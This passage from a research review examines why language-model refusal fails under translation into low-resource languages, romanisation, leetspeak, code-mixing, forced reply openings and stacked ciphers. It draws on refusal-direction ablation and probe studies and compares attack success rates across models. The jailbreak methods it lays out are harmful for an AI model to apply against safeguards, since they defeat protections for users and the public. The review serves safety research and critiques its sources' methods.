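The clearest case of a model recognizing harm without refusing comes from a jailbreak that leaves the request unchanged. In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, Kwon (2026) forced models to begin their replies with "Sure, here is", and Qwen2.5-1.5B's refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 100% to 3%. A model processes tokens in order, so words in the reply can't alter the activations of the prompt before them. Kwon trained a probe, a simple classifier that uses activations, to estimate how harmful a request was. Its average scores were 0.91 to 0.98 for requests that four models answered after the forced opening, about the same as for requests they had refused without it.

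Rewriting a request changes the prompt, so it can also damage the harm signal. Kwon notes that encodings made the probe less accurate.

Such probes are also less general than they look. They are usually evaluated by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, Kwon's probe reached 0.996 on the kinds of request it had learned from, blunt harmful commands and ordinary harmless instructions. It reached only 0.79 on a test set with harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process. A harm probe therefore partly measures the style of a particular data set.

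### One refusal direction in many languages

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, found evidence that languages share a refusal mechanism. They translated harmful and harmless requests into 13 languages and built a refusal direction from 128 requests of each kind. Removing the English direction made models from four families comply with far more harmful requests in all 14 languages. In tests on three models, removing a direction built from German, Chinese or Thai raised compliance to around 90% or more in the other languages where the models normally refuse.

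The directions for different languages also point roughly the same way. In Llama-3.1-8B, the cosines between them were consistently high at the layer and token where the direction worked best. A cosine of 1 means two directions are parallel, and 0 means they are perpendicular.

These models have a refusal mechanism that works across languages, but requests in some languages fail to trigger it. Wang and colleagues attribute this to harmful and harmless requests lying closer together inside the model when they are not in English. They measured the separation with the silhouette score, which compares each point's distance to its own group with its distance to the other group and has a maximum of 1. On Llama-3.1-8B, the score was 0.50 in English and between 0.22 and 0.32 in German, Thai, Yoruba and Chinese.

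But those scores don't match the model's behaviour. Llama complied with 3.5% of harmful requests in German and 82.9% in Yoruba, yet the silhouette score was lower in German (0.22) than in Yoruba (0.32). Wang and colleagues suggest that the harmful Yoruba requests form a compact group, which raises the score even though the group is poorly separated from the harmless requests. If so, the silhouette score is a poor measure of the separation that matters for refusal.

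Their evidence from individual requests is better. Inside the models, the representations of harmful requests that got past refusal lay between those of refused requests and harmless ones. The researchers calculated the difference between the average representations of the successful and refused requests. Adding this difference to the representations of refused requests made 20% to 70% of them succeed, and subtracting it from those of successful requests made the models refuse nearly all of them.

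Adding the English direction to Gemma-2-9B reduced compliance to zero in most languages, but only from 58% to 28% in Yoruba, the one clearly low-resource language in that study. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, repeated the experiments in Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik, using Qwen2.5-14B. The table shows the share of harmful requests the model did not refuse.

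| Language of the request | No change | English direction removed | Bashkir direction removed | Tajik direction removed | English direction added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.9% | 99.8% | 5.9% | 33.2% | – |
| Belarusian | 24.7% | 99.8% | 43.9% | 71.9% | 1% |
| Bashkir | 87.9% | 97.7% | 72.2% | 88.6% | 41% |
| Tajik | 92.0% | 99.1% | 84.6% | 92.0% | 43% |

Removing the English direction eliminated almost all refusals in every language, including the few in Bashkir and Tajik. Removing the Bashkir or Tajik direction worked much less well, even in that language. One likely reason is that the model refuses so rarely in these languages that the difference between harmful and harmless requests carries little information about refusal.

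Ivanova's conclusion that the Tajik and Bashkir directions don't reliably affect refusal in any language is too strong for Tajik, whose direction nearly tripled the share of Belarusian requests that the model did not refuse. The Bashkir direction was almost perpendicular to the English one at layer 30, where Ivanova extracted it, but the two aligned better around layers 35 to 40. Comparing directions at only one layer can therefore miss a signal that appears at another.

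Adding the English direction more than halved the failures in Bashkir and Tajik, but over 40% remained. Some of these may be misunderstandings, because the classifier counted every reply that wasn't a refusal as compliance. The results also come from one model and from machine translations. Ivanova, who checked the translations, knows Russian, Turkish and Farsi, which help least with Bashkir.

### Is the harm missing or only weaker?

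Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, directly tested whether models that fail to refuse a harmful request also fail to represent its harm in their activations. They extended Wang and colleagues' data to 23 languages and used Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in ten high-resource languages, 78.9% in seven medium-resource languages and 43.9% in six low-resource ones: Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba. Between high- and low-resource languages, Gemma's refusal rate fell least, from 94.5% to 70.3%, and Qwen's fell most, from 85.6% to 28.8%.

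The researchers built one harmfulness direction from all ten high-resource languages. Removing it nearly eliminated Qwen's refusals in those languages and cut the other two models' refusal rates to below 15%, so refusal depends on it. They also scored requests in the remaining languages along the same direction. The AUC was above 0.85 in most of these languages and far above chance in all of them, including several where the model refused fewer than half of the harmful requests.

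But harmful requests in the low-resource languages scored lower than those in English or German, though still higher than harmless ones. Adding the direction restored many refusals, and low-resource languages needed more of it than high-resource ones. This matches the invented Swahili example, and Aziz and colleagues conclude that the models mostly fail to act on harm that they do represent.

Some languages fit the pattern less well than the averages suggest. Qwen refused 43.5% of harmful requests in Yoruba, compared with 22.9% in Swahili, but it also refused 39.8% of harmless requests in Yoruba. In Amharic it refused about 5% of both. Whether Qwen refused a request in Yoruba or Amharic therefore had almost nothing to do with whether the request was harmful, regardless of what its activations contained.

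Raising the score also isn't always enough to produce a refusal. Aziz and colleagues built a repair that adds the direction only to requests that a classifier marks as harmful. Of the harmful requests that the models still didn't refuse, 6% had received this addition in Gemma, 50% in Llama and 68% in Qwen. A threshold that is too high in low-resource languages explains Gemma's failures well. In Qwen, something between the harm signal and the reply must also go wrong.

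Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, reach a conclusion that is hard to square with this one. They compared English with Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili, and measured how much of the English signal each language keeps:

retained share = (r_English · r_other) / (r_English · r_English),

where each r is the average for harmful requests minus the average for harmless ones in that language. If harmful and harmless requests lie 5 units apart along the English direction in English and 1 unit apart in Hausa, the retained share is 20%. At layer 16 of Mistral, Llama and Qwen2.5, the retained share was below 10% in 11 of 12 combinations of model and language. In six of them it was negative, which means that harmful requests scored lower than harmless ones on average. The exception was Swahili on Llama, at 27%. Prompts that native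 speakers had adapted to the local culture gave much the same results as literal translations.

A high AUC is compatible with a small retained share, because two groups can lie close together and still barely overlap, but it is normally incompatible with a negative share. Oppong and colleagues found negative shares for Swahili and Amharic on Qwen2.5 and for Amharic on Llama. Aziz and colleagues found the harm still readable in these same combinations of language and model.

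Differences in method may explain some of this disagreement. Aziz and colleagues pooled ten languages and chose each model's layer by testing where removing the direction worked best, which was layer 10 for Llama and layer 15 for Qwen. Oppong and colleagues used only English and reported layer 16 for every model. They also drew their requests from a different collection, and they warn that tokenizers break Amharic into so many pieces that the activations may be distorted. Aziz and colleagues' diagnosis is better supported because they tested it with interventions, while Oppong and colleagues did not add or remove any direction, but it may depend on the kind of request.

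*Minionese* provides a harder test because it pairs each of its 385 harmful requests with a harmless one of the same structure and length. Aziz and colleagues' harmless requests were general instructions, so a direction could separate the two groups partly by topic. On Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Aya-Expanse-8B, a separate probe for each language still distinguished harmful from harmless requests with an AUC of at least 0.85 in high-resource and medium-resource languages. For Yoruba and Zulu, the AUC fell close to chance in the late layers. The harm signal therefore does seem to weaken in some of the lowest-resource languages, at least in the late layers and when topic doesn't help separate the requests.

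The benchmark's researchers also compared the directions that mark harm in English with those in other languages. The smallest angle between the two sets was 40° to 65° for high-resource languages and 85° to 90° for the lowest-resource ones. Random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so the angles for the lowest-resource languages are about what unrelated directions would give. But even the directions for German and Spanish, languages in which the models refuse well, are far from parallel to the English ones by this measure. The measure uses the weights of trained probes, and probes with very different weights can classify the same requests equally well. This may be why Wang and colleagues, who used simple averages, found much closer agreement across languages.

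The researchers conclude that most translated requests carry a usable harm signal that doesn't project far enough onto the refusal direction, but one of their own results complicates this. If refusal depended on whether the harm signal passed a threshold, languages with a stronger harm signal should also have a stronger refusal signal. The correlation between the two was positive on Qwen (r = 0.53) but negative on Aya and Llama (r = −0.79 and −0.68).

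### Between detecting harm and writing a refusal

Refusal may also fail after the model has recognized the harm. In *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, Kompella and Mahajan (2026) traced a refusal through Sarvam-30B, a model for English and Indian languages that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Most layers of this mixture-of-experts model contain 128 small networks, called experts, and send each token through only six of them.

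In the middle of the network, at layer 11 (of layers 0 to 18), the harmfulness directions were almost the same in every language. The average cosine similarity was 0.95 between pairs of Indian languages and 0.90 between English and an Indian language. The signal was stronger in English, where the harmful and harmless averages differed by 37.4, compared with 22 to 25 in the other languages.

The change in activations that accompanies a refusal was nearly perpendicular to the harmfulness direction at every layer, and it grew from 2.2 at layer 4 to 81.7 at layer 18. So Sarvam-30B detects harm along one direction around the middle of the network and represents refusal along another near the end. Zhao and colleagues had found a similar separation between two positions in the prompt.

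Harm recognition and refusal are still connected. When Kompella and Mahajan added the harmfulness direction at layer 10 while the model processed a single token, refusal words became more likely at that layer, but the effect had vanished by the last layer. When they added it again for every token the model generated, the model refused 65% of the harmful requests it had previously answered, compared with 4% of harmless requests. Adding a random direction of the same size changed the outcome for about 13% of the harmful requests. Refusal therefore seems to build up over the course of the reply.

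Differences in which experts the model uses may explain why refusal is less reliable in some languages. Kompella and Mahajan listed the ten experts in each layer whose use was most closely related to harm, and compared the lists for English and the Indian languages. The lists shared five to seven experts at layer 11, but at most two at layer 18, no more than chance would produce. A shared harm signal thus passes through different experts in different languages before it becomes a refusal, and training on English refusals might leave some of those experts unchanged. This explanation remains a hypothesis, since the researchers did not switch English experts on for Hindi requests to see whether refusal returned.

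A second mixture-of-experts model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, showed the same pattern of overlap in the middle and divergence at the end. Kompella and Mahajan ran it without written reasoning, so this test can't confirm that refusal builds up during generation.

### Romanised, disguised and mixed text

Most of this evidence comes from plain translation. *Minionese* proposes two further mechanisms for other rewritings: romanising a language that normally uses another script destroys the harm signal before it reaches the refusal mechanism, and code-switching disrupts an internal step that identifies the prompt's language. But the paper reports activation measurements only for plain translation. The researchers inferred the other two mechanisms from the pattern of attack success rates, and they describe even the explanation for translation as correlational.

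A simpler possible explanation than the code-switching idea is that the model understands the translated words poorly. In the benchmark's prompts, those are exactly the words that make a request harmful, and the rest stays in English. A model that misses their meaning would refuse less often, whether or not it keeps track of the language.

Bin Safi has more direct evidence for romanised text. The experiment took rewritten requests that a model had refused, removed the direction that controls refusal in the original script, and counted how many refusals turned into compliance. If these refusals depend on that direction, removing it should make the model stop refusing. Removing a random direction of the same size changed nothing in any of the five tests. The engagement column gives the share of 200 requests in that form that the model either answered or refused.

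| Model | Form | Engagement | Refusals tested | Refusals that became compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | Arabizi | 52% | 17 | 100% |
| Gemma-3-1B | Arabizi | 56% | 29 | 72% |
| Gemma-3-27B | Arabizi | 88% | 38 | 45% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Leetspeak | 90% | 41 | 29% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Leetspeak | 88% | 46 | 0% |

When Gemma-2-9B refuses a request in Arabizi, it evidently uses the same mechanism as in Arabic, but most Arabizi requests never activate that mechanism. Bin Safi interprets the whole table as showing two regimes. In the first, a model can process little of a rewritten form, and its few refusals come from the ordinary mechanism. In the second, it processes the form well, and refusal depends on something that this one direction doesn't capture.

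The table supports that division only loosely. Gemma-3-27B engages with 88% of Arabizi requests, the same rate as Llama-3.2-3B with leetspeak, but Bin Safi places Gemma among the weak readers. The five rows fit a gradual decline better than a split, but five rows from two model families are too few to establish either pattern.

The 29% for Gemma-2-9B also lacks a firm baseline, because the plain-English figure depends on how the replies were scored. When a judge model classified them, removing the English direction turned only 26% of refusals into compliance in plain English, so the 29% in leetspeak was no decline. When Bin Safi used an automatic check of the wording, the rate fell from 93.5% in plain English to 25.5% in leetspeak. The contrast on Llama-3.2-3B is more consistent, since removing the direction eliminated 30% of refusals in plain English and none in leetspeak, but the 30% figure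 also shows that the direction was only part of that model's refusal mechanism in ordinary English.

Bin Safi also copied activations from the last token of a request in its original script into the same position in the rewritten request, which often restored the refusal. In 27 of 30 combinations of model and form, though, activations from an unrelated harmful request worked about as well as those from the matching one. The rewritten prompt may therefore lack a general signal of harm at that position, rather than the details of the request, but the test can't show where in the network the signal is lost.

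Another comparison used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many simpler features. The original and rewritten versions of a request shared 21% to 54% of their 100 strongest features, compared with 59% to 77% for two paraphrases in the same script. Changing the script reduced the overlap more than changing the language did. Harmless requests lost as much overlap as harmful ones, so rewriting disturbs how these models represent text in general, and the loss of refusal is one consequence.

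For mixed languages, the available evidence concerns individual words. Banerjee and colleagues used integrated gradients, a method that estimates how much each word of a prompt contributed to the reply. In one example, Mistral gave a neutral reply to an English question about the destruction that immigrants supposedly cause, and the word "destruction" had an importance of 0.92 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the question mixed Hindi and English, the corresponding word "nuksan" had an importance of 0.33, and the model gave a prejudiced answer.

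To compare many prompts, the researchers ranked the words of each one by importance and measured

drift = 1 / (rank in English) − 1 / (rank in the mixed prompt).

A word that falls from first to fourth in importance has a drift of 1 − 1/4 = 0.75. Harmful words lost importance when the English prompt drew a safe reply but the mixed-language prompt drew a harmful one, and lost little when both replies were safe or both were harmful. Banerjee and colleagues conclude that mixing languages causes the model to give too little weight to the words that signal harm.

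The change from a safe reply to a harmful one could also be the cause of the drift rather than its result. The method explains a particular reply, and a refusal depends more on the harmful words than an answer does. The researchers compared a safe reply with a harmful one in the cases with large drift, and two replies of the same kind in the others. Some drift would therefore appear even if the model had detected the harmful words equally well both times.

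A follow-up experiment also counts against the simplest version of their explanation. The researchers translated only the most toxic words of English prompts, which should have worked about as well as full mixing if overlooking those words were the whole problem. On Mistral, the success rate was 28% with one word in Bengali and 18% with two, compared with 64% for full mixing. Translating more neutral words gave average rates of 64% to 65% across the ten languages, close to the 72% for full mixing. Banerjee and colleagues infer that the surrounding words matter more for recognising harm than the toxic words themselves.

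Zhou and colleagues got a different result when they translated either the opening of a request or its harmful task: only translating the task reduced refusals. The two results may be compatible, because their task phrases included the context of the harmful words as well as the words themselves. Neither experiment measured activations along a harmfulness or refusal direction.

### Which account fits which cases

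A weakened harm signal best explains why plain translation gets harmful requests past refusal in languages that a model knows moderately well. Harmful requests still score higher than harmless ones, the refusal mechanism still works, and adding back the missing harm signal restores many refusals. Gemma-2-9B fits this account closely. In Kwon's experiments, a weaker version of the forced opening left some requests refused and others answered, and the harm score predicted which requests were refused somewhat better than chance (AUC 0.63 to 0.72). This is roughly the result one would expect if the harm score and other factors both affected refusal.

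A model may have no internal signal that a request in Yoruba, Zulu, or perhaps Twi or Hausa is harmful, particularly when the harmless requests used for comparison closely resemble the harmful ones. The evidence is mixed even within a single language, and a model may recognize blunt threats in Yoruba but miss subtler ones.

Arabizi, ITRANS and leetspeak are the main examples of text whose meaning a model can recover but doesn't use. Models typically fail on these by replying off-topic, whereas if the problem were a weak harm signal, we would expect relevant and harmful answers. The two explanations could still describe stages of the same process, because a model that hasn't worked out what a request says will also give it a low harm score. One could test this by scoring Arabizi requests along the Arabic harmfulness direction and checking whether the low scores go with the off-topic replies.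 Bin Safi's experiments don't include that comparison.

None of the three accounts explains why Qwen2.5-7B still answered some requests after Aziz and colleagues had raised those requests' harm scores, or why Llama-3.2-3B still refused some leetspeak requests after its English refusal direction was removed. These cases suggest that a single direction doesn't capture the whole refusal mechanism.

Ciphers and encodings have the least evidence from inside the model. Zhang and colleagues, who measured the harm gap for homoglyphs, withdrew the result of their probe of the activations, so their study doesn't show whether the models still registered harm in the disguised text. No one appears to have studied the model's internals on prompts that combine a cipher with a change of language. Romanising Hindi and then shifting its letters might each weaken the same harm signal, or the combination might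 stop the model from reading the request at all. So far, the only evidence on which happens comes from the models' replies.

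## Whether combined rewritings compound

To find out whether two rewritings reinforce each other or only make a request harder to read, researchers need replies to the plain request, to versions with each rewriting alone, and to a version with both. Few studies have collected all four sets of replies.

### Measuring an interaction

The success rates in this example are invented.

| | English | Translated |
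|---|---|---|
| Ordinary letters | 5% | 20% |
| Cipher | 20% | 50% |

The two rewritings together succeed more often than either does alone, but they reinforce each other only if their combined success rate is also higher than we would expect from their separate effects. The interaction is the difference between the observed and expected rates, and there are two common ways to calculate the expected rate.

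The simpler way is to add differences. The cipher alone and translation alone each add 15 percentage points, so the prediction is 5 + 15 + 15 = 35%. The observed 50% is 15 points higher.

The alternative is to add log-odds. The log-odds of a success rate p are log(p / (1 − p)). A rate of 5% corresponds to odds of 1 to 19, and a rate of 20% to odds of 1 to 4, which are 4.75 times as high. Adding log-odds multiplies the odds, so the predicted odds are 1/19 × 4.75 × 4.75, or about 1.19 to 1. This is a success rate of 54%, slightly above the observed 50%.

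Neither adding differences in success rates nor adding log-odds predicts the effect of a combination correctly in general. Differences in success rates measure how many extra harmful answers a combination produces. Log-odds suit a model with a harm score and a soft threshold. If each rewriting lowers the score by a fixed amount, and the chance of an answer follows an S-shaped logistic curve, then the effects on the log-odds add up. Adding log-odds also never predicts a success rate above 100%, as adding differences can.

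The safest definition is therefore that two rewritings compound only when their combined success rate exceeds both predictions. They cancel when the combination succeeds less often than the better one alone. They reach a ceiling when one already removes nearly all refusals, leaving the other little to add.

Interactions are also hard to measure because they combine the random error of four success rates. With 100 requests in each condition, the 15-point interaction in the example would have a margin of error of about 15 points.

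### Recovery, refusal and usability

A simple model helps to explain why combinations can go either way. To get harmful help from a rewritten request, an attacker needs the language model to recover enough of the meaning, not refuse, and write an answer good enough to use:

P(harmful help) = P(recovered) × P(not refused, if recovered) × P(usable, if recovered and not refused).

Each added rewriting can raise the middle term and lower the other two. The numbers in the next table are again invented, and its last column assumes that the model never refuses a request it can't read.

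| Rewritings | Recovered | Not refused, if recovered | Usable | Harmful help | All replies that aren't refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 5% | 100% | 5% | 5% |
| One | 90% | 40% | 90% | 32% | 46% |
| Two | 60% | 80% | 80% | 38% | 88% |
| Three | 20% | 95% | 60% | 11% | 99% |

As rewritings are added, harmful help rises and then falls, while refusals keep falling. Counting every reply other than a refusal as a success would therefore make three rewritings look the most dangerous, although they produce less than a third as much harmful help as two. Real models can also violate the last column's assumption, as Mistral-7B did when it refused every request in bold letters that it couldn't read.

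Nguyen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found in *Three Minds, One Legend* that Claude 3.7 Sonnet recovered fewer requests with each cipher added to the stack, while attack success first rose and then fell.

High success rates for stacked rewritings can also come from repeated attempts. Huang (2024), in *Plentiful Jailbreaks with String Compositions*, found that a single random composition rarely worked on the Claude and GPT-4o models of the time, but that at least one of 25 random compositions worked on more than 80% of requests. If the tries were independent, a success rate of 7% to 9% per try would produce this result. Trying 20 single rewritings separately worked about as well, so composing rewritings brought no clear gain on average.

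### Two jailbreak methods in ten languages

*Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* contains the clearest complete comparisons, although neither of its jailbreak methods is a cipher. One method turns a request into a formula of formal logic. The bread request might become, in symbols, "there is an x such that x is a recipe and x is for bread". The researchers changed the language by translating only the names inside the formula. The other method is an existing adversarial prompt optimised to stop GPT-4o from refusing.

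On GPT-4o, the logic method succeeded on 44% to 65% of 200 requests in each of the ten languages, while the adversarial prompt's success depended heavily on the language. The study also reports results for plain requests in each language, so we can calculate both predictions.

| Model, language and method | English, plain | English, with method | Other language, plain | Both | Differences predict | Log-odds predict |
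|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Bengali, adversarial prompt | 4.0% | 15.0% | 8.0% | 82.0% | 19% | 27% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, Bengali, adversarial prompt | 13.5% | 47.5% | 38.0% | 87.5% | 72% | 78% |
| GPT-4o, Turkish, adversarial prompt | 4.0% | 15.0% | 6.0% | 5.0% | 17% | 21% |
| GPT-4o, Bengali, logic | 4.0% | 61.0% | 8.0% | 63.0% | 65% | 77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Bengali, logic | 6.0% | 74.0% | 54.0% | 30.5% | over 100% | 98% |

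The adversarial prompt and Bengali compound strongly on GPT-4o and more weakly on Llama-3.1-70B. The same prompt and Turkish cancel on GPT-4o. Logic and Bengali roughly add on GPT-4o, mainly because Bengali alone has little effect. On Llama-3.1-8B, logic and Bengali cancel, and the combination does worse than either part alone. All five results have the same direction on a second set of 520 requests, where GPT-4o's rate for the adversarial prompt in Bengali is even higher, at 92.5%.

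Testing only in English can miss an interaction between an adversarial prompt and the language of the request. In English, Claude Sonnet 4 answered 6% of plain requests and none with the adversarial prompt, so the prompt looks harmless. In Turkish, the prompt raised the rate from 5% to 44%. The researchers report that Sonnet 4 usually resists such tricks in English, and they think it may recognise them. If so, switching to Turkish made the trick harder to recognise, even though it barely changed how often the model refused plain requests.

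The logic results fit the idea that a second rewriting works less well in a language the model handles poorly. Averaged over the six models, plain requests succeeded 7% of the time in English and 32% in Telugu. The logic method raised the English rate to 58% but slightly lowered the Telugu rate, to 29%. On the second set of requests, logic raised the Telugu rate from 23% to 35%, but adding the separate effects of Telugu and logic would have predicted 72%. The researchers suggest that models are better at interpreting unusual prompts in high-resource languages.

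This explanation is plausible but untested. The reported unsafe rates exclude any replies the judge labeled "invalid", so they don't show how many Telugu failures came from misunderstanding. Some results also vary greatly between the two sets of requests. Qwen2.5-7B gave unsafe answers to 19% of the Telugu logic prompts in one set and 78% in the other. No native speaker had checked the Swahili labels, although agreement on the other nine languages was acceptable.

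### Romanising a translated request

Romanised Hindi is already a combination, because it changes both the language and the script. *Minionese* compares it with ordinary translation on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Aya-Expanse-8B. The researchers rewrote each harmful request in four ways:

- plain translation;
- code-switching, which translates only the harmful words and leaves the rest in English;
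- transliteration, which translates the request and then changes the script;
- "translationese", which translates the request, translates it back into English and then translates it again.

Transliteration into Latin letters greatly raised success rates for languages with their own script. On Llama, the rate for Hindi rose from 15% in Devanagari to 99% in Latin letters, and romanised Chinese and Korean reached 97% and 99%. On Aya, the rate for Korean rose from 14% to 98%.

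These rates count any reply the judge didn't classify as a refusal, and most of the romanised requests that Bin Safi tested on comparable models got off-topic replies. The 97% to 99% rates therefore show that refusals almost disappeared, but they don't measure how often the models gave harmful help. Romanised Chinese is probably especially hard to read because the benchmark's version omits tone marks. "Give me a recipe for bread" becomes "gei wo mian bao de shi pu", in which a syllable such as "shi" could stand for dozens of characters.

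The results for languages that already use Latin letters are stranger. On Qwen, success fell from 90% to 0% for Scottish Gaelic and from 75% to 0% for Yoruba when the translated requests were romanised. Success on Aya was also 0% for both. Romanising Gaelic should change almost nothing. For example, "aran", the word for bread, stays "aran". The conversion might remove accents, which could matter in Yoruba, where they distinguish words, but losing a few accents in Gaelic seems unlikely to reduce success from 90% to 0%.

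Other figures from the same experiment are also inconsistent. *Minionese* puts Qwen's rates for romanised Yoruba and Gaelic 38 and 44 percentage points below English, but if both rates are 0%, they should be equally far below it. Romanised Russian is 48 points below English, which would mean Qwen answered at least 48% of the English requests, but Zhang and colleagues found that the same model refused about 92% of a different set of harmful English requests. An error in converting the text or calculating the rates seems more likely than a real safety benefit from romanising Gaelic. *Minionese* attributes the whole pattern to "script identity", but its evidence for that is much stronger in Hindi and Korean than in Gaelic and Yoruba.

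The benchmark also can't show whether translation and script interact, because it doesn't include English in an unfamiliar script. It shows only that romanisation removes many more refusals after translation into Hindi or Korean.

The other two rewritings had smaller or less consistent effects. Translationese raised success from 15% to 48% for Hindi on Llama and from 14% to 51% for Korean on Aya. Some of this increase may occur because repeated translation changes the request itself, possibly making it less harmful. On Llama, translating only the harmful words and leaving the rest in English gave success rates of 82% in Yoruba and 85% in Zulu, lower than the 100% and 97% for full translation.

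*IndicJR* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) found that romanisation had the opposite effect. Averaged over 12 models and 12 South Asian languages, prompts with jailbreak wording succeeded 75.5% of the time in native script, 41.6% when romanised and 48.8% when native and romanised lines alternated. However, the underlying tasks were harmless. Models had to refuse, comply or abstain in a fixed format, and complying counted as a successful jailbreak. An answer in the wrong format counted as abstaining, so a model confused by romanised text would look safer.

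When the researchers removed the fixed format, nearly every reply counted as a success, as expected for a harmless task. The fall from 75.5% to 41.6% therefore suggests that romanisation makes models less likely to complete a task as instructed. This is compatible with the high rates in *Minionese*, since the same rewriting can stop models refusing harmful requests and also make them worse at carrying out any request. Neither study measures how much harmful help models still give after both effects.

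### Mixed languages with misspelled words

*Code-Mixed Phonetic Perturbations for Red-Teaming LLMs* starts with 460 harmful English prompts, all phrased as hypothetical scenarios. It rewrites them in a mixture of Hindi and English in Latin letters, then misspells sensitive words phonetically. In the bread request, "mujhe bread banane ki recipe batao" might become "mujhe bred banane ki resipi batao". The last two columns of the table give relevance, the share of non-refusal replies that addressed the request.

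| Model | Success: English | Success: mixed | Success: mixed and misspelled | Relevance: English | Relevance: mixed and misspelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 10% | 25% | 50% | 100% | 99% |
| Llama-3-8B | 6% | 34% | 63% | 99% | 95% |
| Gemma-1.1-7B | 24% | 65% | 55% | 98% | 65% |
| Mistral-7B | 68% | 74% | 68% | 99% | 74% |

GPT-4o mini and Llama-3-8B kept understanding the prompts, and attacks on them succeeded more often at each step. Gemma and Mistral understood the misspelled prompts less well, and attacks on them succeeded less often at the last step. The recovery and refusal model would predict these results, including the difference between models that are better and worse at understanding altered prompts.

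The results still can't show whether mixing and misspelling compound, because the researchers didn't test misspelled English. If misspelling alone had raised GPT-4o mini's rate by 25 points, the two effects would simply add. In the researchers' published example, the last step, which introduced the misspellings, also replaced several English words with Hindi ones, so some of the increase may come from further language mixing.

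The study did test every combination of these three forms with four standard jailbreak templates, and adding a template often lowered the success rate. Mixed and misspelled prompts succeeded on 50% of requests against GPT-4o mini and 63% against Llama-3-8B. Adding a template cut these rates to 0–18% on GPT-4o mini and 0–21% on Llama, apparently because both models had learned to refuse the templates. On Gemma and Mistral, the templates already succeeded on 80–99% of English prompts, and changing the text made little difference.

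A filter separate from the model can also offset a rewriting's effect on the model. When the researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Flash Image for 110 harmful images, switching from English to mixed and misspelled prompts reduced the model's refusals from 34 to 23 but increased the number of requests blocked by the service's content filter from 39 to 53. The overall success rate fell from 30% to 25%. On Nano Banana Pro, a newer image model based on Gemini 3 Pro, the success rate rose from 45% to 65%.

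### Mixed speech with invented words

*SpeechJBB* (Ceccatelli, Jeon and Adelani, 2026) tested language mixing with and without added pseudo-words in spoken requests. It turned 100 harmful requests into synthetic speech in English, French, German, Italian and Spanish, and in all ten pairs of these languages. It then inserted the pseudo-words, which sound plausible but mean nothing, around the harmful terms. Every original word stayed in place, so this is closer to adding noise than to using a cipher. The table compares requests in one language with mixtures of two languages other than English, both without pseudo-words and with enough to add 50% to the original length.

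| Model | One language | Pseudo-words only | Two languages only | Both | Differences predict | Log-odds predict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of nine models | 16.4% | 23.6% | 20.9% | 25.5% | 28% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 6.8% | 17.2% | 16.8% | 23.8% | 27% | 37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.7% | 6.9% | 7.9% | 10.4% | 12% | 19% |
| Gemma 3n | 4.6% | 11.8% | 14.2% | 24.3% | 21% | 31% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 5.2% | 7.2% | 12.3% | 21.0% | 14% | 17% |
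| Voxtral | 46.8% | 62.4% | 49.8% | 49.2% | 65% | 65% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 23.6% | 36.2% | 27.8% | 25.3% | 40% | 41% |

On average, the combination succeeds more often than either change alone but falls short of both predictions. Voxtral and Audio Flamingo 3 account for the whole shortfall, because adding a second language to requests with pseudo-words reduced the success rate on both. Without these two models, the average is about one point above the prediction from adding differences.

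In the table, only Qwen3-Omni's result exceeds both predictions. Gemma 3n's result falls between them, as in the invented example at the start, so whether it counts as compounding depends on the scale. Differences of a few points could also be due to chance, since every condition uses the same 100 underlying requests.

Mixing languages made the models worse at understanding speech even though it raised the average attack success rate. On matched harmless requests, the models answered 70.9% in one language but only 55.7% in two languages other than English. Off-topic or evasive replies rose from 4.6% to 16.7%. Refusal of harmful requests must therefore have weakened more than enough to offset the loss of understanding.

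The benefit of mixing languages is less certain than the table suggests. The single-language average includes English, usually the safest of the five, but the mixed prompts contain none, so part of the increase from 16.4% to 20.9% may come from removing English. When one of the two languages was English, the success rate was only 17.0%, and adding pseudo-words raised it to 24.8%, close to the 24% that either prediction gives. The judge was also less reliable for mixtures without English, agreeing with human annotators on 77% of replies, compared with 88% for a single language. Most disagreements were about whether a reply that wasn't a refusal gave harmful help.

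### When the answer becomes less useful

A second rewriting can reduce success even if the model has stopped refusing. Addagada (2026), in *Structural Jailbreaks Generalize but Do Not Compound*, tested a jailbreak that succeeded on 80% to 100% of English requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash and the smaller Flash-Lite. Requiring the answer in Spanish, Hindi or Arabic lowered the rate in 11 of 12 comparisons, with the largest drop, from 100% to 33%, in Arabic. The judge counted only specific, usable answers as successes, and Addagada thinks the models often wrote vaguer ones in other languages. In some conditions the larger model replied in English despite the instruction, mostly without helping, so the added language may also have prompted refusals.

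This pilot was small, with 30 requests per condition, and its 12 comparisons share only four English baselines, so they are weaker evidence than 12 separate experiments. The English jailbreak already succeeded almost 100% of the time, which left little room for a second weakness to add anything. Addagada also didn't test plain requests with answers in the other languages, so the results show that the combination was usually less effective than the English jailbreak, but not how large the interaction was.

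The language of the answer also mattered in *IndicSafeEval* (2026), which tested persuasive prompts on Gemma3-4B and Qwen3-8B. For illegal activities, Punjabi prompts succeeded 68.9% of the time when the model could choose the language of its answer and 82.2% when it had to use English. An attacker who writes in Punjabi may do better by requiring an English answer. *Helpful to a Fault* attributes some of its low success rates outside English to agents that took harmful steps but used their tools too poorly to achieve the goal. In the same tests, GPT-5.1 showed no clear differences between languages.

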